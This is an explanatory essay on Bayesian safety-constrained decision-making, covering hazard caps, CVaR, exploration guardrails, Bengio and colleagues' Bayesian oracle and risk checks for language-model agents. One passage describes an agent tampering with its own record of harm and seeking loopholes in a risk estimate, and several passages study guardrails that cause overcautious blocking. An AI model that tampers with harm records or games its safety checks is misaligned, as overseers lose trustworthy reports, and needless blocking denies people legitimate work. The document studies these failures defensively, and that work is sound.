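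## Turning a hazard estimate into a decision

A tracker with a correct and up-to-date belief about a hazard still needs a rule for acting on that belief. The sixth premise of the argument for the tracker is that this rule turns the belief into the right action. Calibration does not guarantee this, because two agents with the same calibrated posterior can make opposite choices, for instance if one plans further ahead or gives more weight to bad outcomes.

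### One crossing and a hundred

The robot needs only the mean of its posterior to decide whether to cross the short route once. The mean is also enough for a fixed number of crossings if failures are recoverable. Under Beta(1, 99), a robot committed to 100 crossings expects one failure and a loss of 50 units, and it would expect the same under a wider or narrower posterior with the same mean.

The mean is not enough if a failure destroys the robot. At a known rate p, the chance of surviving n crossings is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the robot has to average this over its belief. Under Beta(1, 99) the average is

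99/(99 + n)

which is 49.7% for 100 crossings. If the robot instead treats the mean of 0.01 as the true rate, it gets 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%.

The second figure is too low because the chance of survival falls steeply at first, then more slowly, as the rate rises. At a rate of 0.02, the chance of surviving 100 crossings is 23 percentage points lower than at 0.01, but at a rate of zero it is 63 points higher, so safe sites raise the average more than dangerous ones lower it.

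The gap also has an explanation in terms of learning. The correct figure is a product of 100 factors:

(99/100) × (100/101) × … × (198/199) = 99/199

Each factor is the chance of surviving one more crossing, given that all the earlier ones were safe. A robot that reaches its hundredth crossing is probably at one of the safer sites, so its chance of failing on that crossing is 1/199, about half the initial 0.01. Using 0.01 throughout ignores the evidence from the safe crossings. The size of the error depends on how confident the robot was in its initial estimate.

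| Belief | Chance of failing on the next crossing | Chance of surviving 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 78.3% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 49.7% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1% | 38.4% |
| Certain that p = 0.01 | 1% | 36.6% |

This can reverse a decision. Suppose each crossing saves 1 unit and a fatal failure loses 120. Under Beta(1, 99), the next crossing loses 0.2 units on average. Over a plan of 100 crossings, a robot that assumes a constant hazard of 0.01 expects to lose about 12.7 units, but the correct expectation is a gain of 9.1 units. Each of the first 20 crossings loses units on average, but a robot that survives them has good reason to think the route is safer than it first believed.

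Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, make the same correction for bridges with growing fatigue cracks. To predict the risk over several intervals, they remove the simulated bridges that fail in each interval and rescale the belief over the survivors before moving to the next. The survivors' risk can still rise from one interval to the next because their cracks keep growing.

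### Planning with what the robot will learn

If failures are recoverable, the robot can change its plan after each one. In a Bayes-adaptive decision problem, the agent's belief is part of the situation it plans for, along with its position and the time left. Let V be the value of the best plan with T trips left and a belief of Beta(a, b), and let m = a/(a + b). Then V(a, b, T) is the larger of two quantities, one for each route:

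long way round: V(a, b, T − 1)

short route: 1 − 50m + m × V(a + 1, b, T − 1) + (1 − m) × V(a, b + 1, T − 1)

With no trips left, the value is zero. The second line already includes the value of information, because a failure and a safe crossing lead to different beliefs and perhaps to different later choices. Under Beta(1, 49), for example, the mean is exactly 0.02, so the routes have equal expected value for a robot with one trip left. With 100 trips left, crossing until the first failure is worth about 21 units, and the best plan is worth at least that much.

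This calculation is simpler when every failure is fatal. A robot that reaches a given step must have had no failures, so it can compute its hazard estimate for each step in advance and settle the whole plan before it starts.

If failures are recoverable and there is only one route, 100 trips can produce 5,151 different records, and a computer can work backwards through all of them in an instant. With ten bridges that each need a separate record, there are about 3 × 10²² possibilities, too many to solve the problem exactly. Practical methods include planning only a few steps ahead, approximating the set of beliefs with a grid, and restricting the agent to simple policies such as a threshold.

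### Three rules for one posterior

The agent must also decide how to weigh bad outcomes against good ones. The simplest rule is to minimise expected loss. A second rule forbids any action whose probability of harm exceeds a cap. A third uses CVaR, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For one crossing under Beta(1, 99), the table uses a 2% cap and calculates CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes. Failures make up 1% of all outcomes but 10% of the worst tenth, so CVaR gives them ten times the weight they have in the expected loss.

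| Saving | Loss from a failure | Expected result | With a 2% cap | CVaR over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +0.5, cross | Cross | −4, go round |
| 1 | 500 | −4, go round | Cross | −49, go round |
| 20 | 50 | +19.5, cross | Cross | +15, cross |

The cap allows all three crossings because it doesn't depend on the saving or the loss. This is a serious weakness when the stakes vary, but it also means nobody has to assign a value to the harm.

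The effect of a risk cap over many crossings depends on whether it applies to each crossing or to the whole plan. Under Beta(1, 99), a cap of 2% per crossing allows any number of crossings, although a robot has only a 9% chance of surviving 1,000 of them if failures are fatal. A cap of 5% on the whole plan allows only five crossings. In the example where a fatal failure loses 120 units, those five crossings lose 0.9 units on average. The 5% cap rules out the plan of 100 crossings, which gains 9.1 units on average but destroys about half the robots that follow it.

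A stricter rule requires confidence that the hazard rate itself is low. If the robot has to be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.02, it goes round, because under Beta(1, 99) the probability of that is only 86.5%. The more spread out the belief is, the more caution this rule adds. An observer who sees only the robot's choices could easily mistake the rule for a pessimistic prior, and the same confusion arose with the timid mice.

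### A cap on risk during exploration

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) built a learning agent around a rule of this kind in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*. In their main test, the agent has to cross a slippery bridge on a 20 × 20 grid without entering unsafe squares. It can see which squares within two steps are unsafe, but it has to learn how reliably its actions work. For each square and action, it keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The distribution has a pseudo-count for each square where the agent might land, and the agent adds one to the count for the square where it does land. The mean probability of landing on a given square is that square's share of the total count.

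Before each move, the agent goes through five steps.

1. It calculates the risk of entering an unsafe square within a few steps. It uses the mean probabilities and assumes that it will follow its first action with whatever looks safest.
2. It approximates the variance of that risk from the variances and covariances of the Dirichlet distributions, treating the risk as a linear function of small changes in the probabilities.
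3. It combines the two into an upper bound, mean + √(variance × C/(1 − C)). By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with this mean and variance lies below the bound with probability at least C, whatever the shape of its distribution.
4. It allows only actions whose bound is within the cap. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest mean risk.
5. A standard reinforcement learner, which is interested only in reward, chooses among the allowed actions.

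Suppose a robot has a Beta(1, 99) belief and a cap of 0.02. At a confidence C of 90%, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 0.040, which is above the cap, so the robot would go round. The exact 90% bound for this distribution is 0.023, so Cantelli's inequality is quite conservative here. At 50% confidence, the Cantelli bound is 0.0199, which is just below the cap, so the robot would cross.

The first step uses the means of the agent's beliefs in a calculation over several steps, the same shortcut that gave the wrong answer for the hundred crossings. The error is small over two steps when the belief is firm. For two crossings under Beta(1, 99), the correct chance of failure is 1.98%, and the shortcut gives 1.99%. The shortcut is exact if no path repeats the same action on the same square, because the agent's beliefs about different square-action pairs are independent.

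More worryingly, C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a square, so the allowance for uncertainty eventually disappears, even for actions the agent has never tried there. Mitta and colleagues prove that the risk estimates converge to the true risks, but they assume that the agent tries every reachable action infinitely often, which an agent that successfully avoids dangerous actions does not do.

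The experiments compared three priors. The uniform prior has one pseudo-count for every outcome. The weak prior has 12 for the intended direction and the strong prior has 96, and both have one for each other outcome. The strong prior matches the true 4% chance of slipping, while the weak prior implies 25%. The results below are averages over ten runs with five available actions.

| Prior | Cap on risk | Episodes | Successes | Failures | Failures per 100 episodes |
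|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 10.8 |
| Uniform | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 27.9 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 6.4 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Strong | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Strong | 0.3% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 66.0 |

With the uniform prior, the stricter cap led to more than twice as many failures per episode. At first every action near an unsafe square looked riskier than 1%, so the agent chose at random among equally bad options. If the chosen action did no harm, it then looked safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one square it kept choosing to stay put until it slipped. This is the avoidance trap again, but here it made the agent less safe as well as less successful.

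At the 1% cap, the weak prior led to far fewer failures than the accurate one because it exaggerated the chance of slipping. A wrong belief can therefore produce better safety figures than a correct one. But with nine actions instead of five, the agent with the weak prior succeeded in only 17.6 of 500 episodes under the same cap, compared with 444.7 when the cap was loosened to 33%.

In a second test, based on the game Pacman, the agent did slightly better when it calculated risk over three steps instead of two, failing 68 times instead of 77 before its success rate passed 75%. Mitta and colleagues concede that looking further ahead may have acted like a stricter cap. They counted successes, failures and steps, but did not check whether moves with a stated risk of 1% led to an unsafe square 1% of the time. This can't be inferred from the failure counts, because the cap applies to the next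 two steps and an episode can last 400 steps.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

A posterior average can understate the danger when only a minority of theories predict disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. If one of the plausible theories is correct, the highest estimate of harm among them can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate, even if nobody knows which theory that is.

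The simpler version assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product as the bound. With enough data, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not give the amount of data required.

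The second version drops the independence assumption. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory on this shortlist. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

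1. Let w be the posterior probability of the true theory. When that theory generates the data, the expected value of 1/w never rises from one observation to the next.
2. The chance that 1/w ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, w never falls below δ times its prior value.
3. In that case w is always larger than α. Since the combined probability of any set of theories is at most 1, the true theory stays on the shortlist.

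Suppose the robot considers hazard rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 equally likely, and will use a route only if it calculates a risk below 0.02. It watches carts cross before setting out. For δ = 5%, α must be below 0.0167, and the table uses 0.016.

| Figure the robot uses | Safe crossings needed | Chance of such a record if the rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 11 | 31% |
| Bound from the largest product | 25 | 7% |
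| Bound from the shortlist | 35 | 2.5% |

The shortlist protects the robot much better on a bad route and only delays it on a good one. The delay grows with the number of theories, because each has a smaller share of the prior and α has to shrink to match. Nobody knows the true theory's prior probability, so a cautious engineer has to base α on the least probable theory the guarantee should cover. There is no guarantee if the true theory has a prior probability of zero.

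Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The machine explodes when a reward exceeds a limit, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. The team ran each guardrail for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

A guardrail that knew the true harm probabilities kept deaths near zero when the cap was small. At a cap of 10% per step, deaths were common even with this knowledge, since 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of death. The posterior average also prevented deaths at small caps, but at larger ones it often let the agent die and generally earned less reward than the guardrail with full knowledge. The shortlist guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to zero, which left few deaths and little reward, and blocked so little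 when α was close to one that deaths were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

The hidden list has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In the simulation, the bound was at or above the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires. But most of these successes were on less dangerous actions, and when the true harm probability was 50%, a bound with a large α was usually too low. Bengio and colleagues did not compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies. The bound is designed to overestimate harm, but the posterior average should be calibrated over many episodes because the simulation drew its hidden lists from the agent's own prior.

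They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. While the record is accurate, the data can't be used to distinguish these theories, so a small enough α keeps both on the shortlist. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The problems they leave open include how to limit overcaution, perhaps with a mentor's help, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

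### Caution that fades with uncertainty

An agent could also start cautious and relax as it learns. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) formalises this in a framework called RATTL. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each of several types of environment it might be in. The agent plans for the worst case among all predictions within a certain distance of its average prediction. That distance is a constant β times the entropy of the belief, which is greatest when all types are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain of the type.

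They measure distance by how much probability has to move and how far (the Wasserstein distance). If there are only two outcomes, one good and one catastrophic, the worst case adds a simple margin to the catastrophe's probability q:

worst-case probability = q + β × entropy/D

where D is the distance between the outcomes. This is equivalent to using CVaR over the worst fraction q/(q + β × entropy/D) of outcomes. For a robot with q = 0.01, a margin of 0.01 doubles the weight of failure, the same as averaging over the worst half. As the agent learns and entropy falls, the fraction rises to one and the agent minimises expected cost.

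In a worked example, an agent has to cross a bridge that is either benign or adversarial. Sprinting lowers the agent's score by 1, and crawling lowers it by 20. Reaching the other side adds 100, and falling subtracts 1,000. The agent falls if it sprints on an adversarial bridge, but crawling always gets it across. It crawls until it is 98.3% sure that the bridge is benign, and then sprints.

Entropy doesn't make the agent more cautious in this example. An agent that only maximises expected value would value crawling at 80 and the other action at 1,100 times its confidence minus 1,001, so it would switch at the same 98.3%. The safety margin lowers the value of both actions equally, so it cancels out. Ganguly and Křetínský note that the threshold does not depend on β here, but could if the two actions faced different ambiguity. The margin also makes crawling look worse than it can be. At even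 odds, the agent values crawling at −682, although crawling never leads to a fall on either type of bridge.

Entropy measures only how sure the agent is, so an agent that is wrongly certain it is safe gets no safety margin. The framework guarantees that the agent's value lies between a worst-case floor and the average value it could achieve if it knew the type. Its convergence result requires observations that keep distinguishing the types, and an agent that avoids the hazard may not get them. Exact planning is feasible only for a small number of types. The results for the bridge all come from formulas, with no learning runs and no test of calibration.

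### When to close a bridge

Li and colleagues use real monitoring data to study a bridge manager who must regularly choose between keeping the bridge open and issuing a warning that closes it. The manager holds a belief about quantities such as the depth of fatigue cracks and the stress on the steel, and updates it with strain or cable-force measurements. Closing the bridge causes detours and lost time, while leaving it open risks deaths and rebuilding as well as the same disruption.

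This is a Bayes-adaptive problem, and solving it fully would require a plan for every possible belief. The method instead considers only policies that close the bridge when the predicted risk over a set period passes a threshold. It simulates many possible futures, calculates the average loss for each threshold, and chooses the threshold with the lowest. A threshold determines only when a simulated future stops, so the same set of simulations can be used to compare every threshold. At the next decision, the method repeats the calculation with the new data.

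Li and colleagues compare two policies that take costs into account, one that fixes its threshold at the start and one that recalculates it at each decision. For a Swedish railway bridge with a cracked truss member, the expected total cost was €3.31 million with the fixed threshold and €1.287 million with the updated one. The fixed threshold would also have delayed the warning from month 24 to month 50 or later. These figures are the model's predictions, and the calculation used five later sets of measurements that a manager would not yet have had. Li and colleagues therefore describe the case as a retrospective demonstration.

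The optimised thresholds near the damage were puzzlingly low, at a failure probability of about 0.06%. By the paper's figures, closing the Swedish bridge would cost about €4.3 million and a collapse about €22 million, so a manager who considered one interval at a time would close it only at a failure probability of about 20%. The option to wait for more data should raise that threshold, so the costs alone don't explain the low thresholds.

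A Chinese cable-stayed bridge was a better test because the method forecast the coming year's measurements. It issued a warning for one cable in month 53, and inspectors found broken wires in that cable in the sixth year. It gave no warning for a healthy neighbouring cable. This is encouraging, but two cables are too few to show whether the predicted failure probabilities are calibrated. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of average stress becomes more certain with each new measurement, even an anomalous one, and that it can be overconfident when stress cycles are correlated.

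### Language-model agents

Two systems from 2026 apply these ideas to agents built on language models. The first, *Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), estimates how well an agent's skills work, where a skill is a reusable set of written instructions for a type of task. It applies the Beta-Bernoulli update to each skill's verified successes and failures, starting from a uniform prior. It also keeps a more detailed model that accounts for context and failure type, and this model guided the choice of instructions in the experiments. The system rewrites a skill after the same type of failure has occurred twice, and retires it after at least three failures if its estimated success rate is below 45%.

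On 40 financial reasoning tasks, agents using the system's own software solved 28 with each of two DeepSeek models, while a version that used raw success frequencies solved 15 and 18. With different agent software, the system solved 21 and 26 and the raw-frequency version solved 21 and 23, so the advantage is not consistent. Many of the cheaper raw-frequency runs on the system's own software ended before producing a valid answer.

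Wu and colleagues also calculate when the Beta estimate has a smaller average squared error than the raw frequency. With n observations and a true success rate s, this requires

s(1 − s) ≥ n/(8n + 4)

After one observation, the uniform prior gives a lower expected squared error than the raw frequency if the true rate is between about 9% and 91%. With more observations, that range narrows to between 15% and 85%. Rare hazards fall outside it. At a failure rate of 1%, the uniform prior's squared error after ten observations is about seven times that of the raw frequency. But the raw frequency is then usually zero, and an estimate of zero would justify any risk, so squared error is a poor guide to which estimate is safer to act on. The experiments measured task accuracy and the amount of text processed, so they don't show whether skills with an estimated success rate of 70% succeed 70% of the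 time.

The second system, AMV-Guard, decides whether an agent can rely on something it remembers. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address stored sixty days ago. The agent might reasonably use it for routine documents but should check it before sending something valuable. AMV-Guard finds the facts that an action depends on and estimates the probability that each is wrong. Before deciding, it looks for checks that could change the decision enough to be worth running. It allows the action only if the expected loss is within a limit and no greater than the loss from declining, and if the probability of a large loss is also within a limit.

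Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, and the loss is 1 unit for declining and 0.05 units for a check that is right 90% of the time. Without the limits on risk, the choice with the lowest expected loss depends on the loss from a wrong delivery.

| Loss from a wrong delivery | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 2.6 units | Send it without checking |
| Between about 2.6 and 77 units | Check first |
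| Above 77 units | Decline without checking |

In the last row even a reassuring check leaves a 1.2% chance that the address is wrong, which is too high for such a large loss. The belief about the address is the same in all three rows.

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard on 640 cases in a simulated set of phone tools, with three sets of random observations. Without any checks, 67% of the 600 cases they could assess led to a harmful action. AMV-Guard allowed none, but the agent acted in only 44% of cases. The three rounds reused the same 600 cases, so by the rule of three, zero harmful actions is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 0.5%. AMV-Guard also spent 34% less on checks than a version that did not adapt its choice of checks to earlier results. When they moved the core of the system to a different simulated environment, 7.9% of cases led to harm.

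They also tested calibration by grouping remembered facts by their stated probability of error and comparing that probability with the share of each group that was actually wrong. The average gap was 0.319 when they used the language model's own confidence. It fell to 0.082 after they fitted a statistical correction to training data and selected it on separate cases, so the improvement came from engineers' checks against outcomes and not from Bayesian updating alone. An average gap of eight percentage points may be tolerable when a remembered fact has a 30% chance of being out of date, but it is far too large for a rule that must distinguish a 1% hazard from a 2% one. The test covered errors in memory, so it does not establish that the probabilities of harm calculated from them are calibrated.
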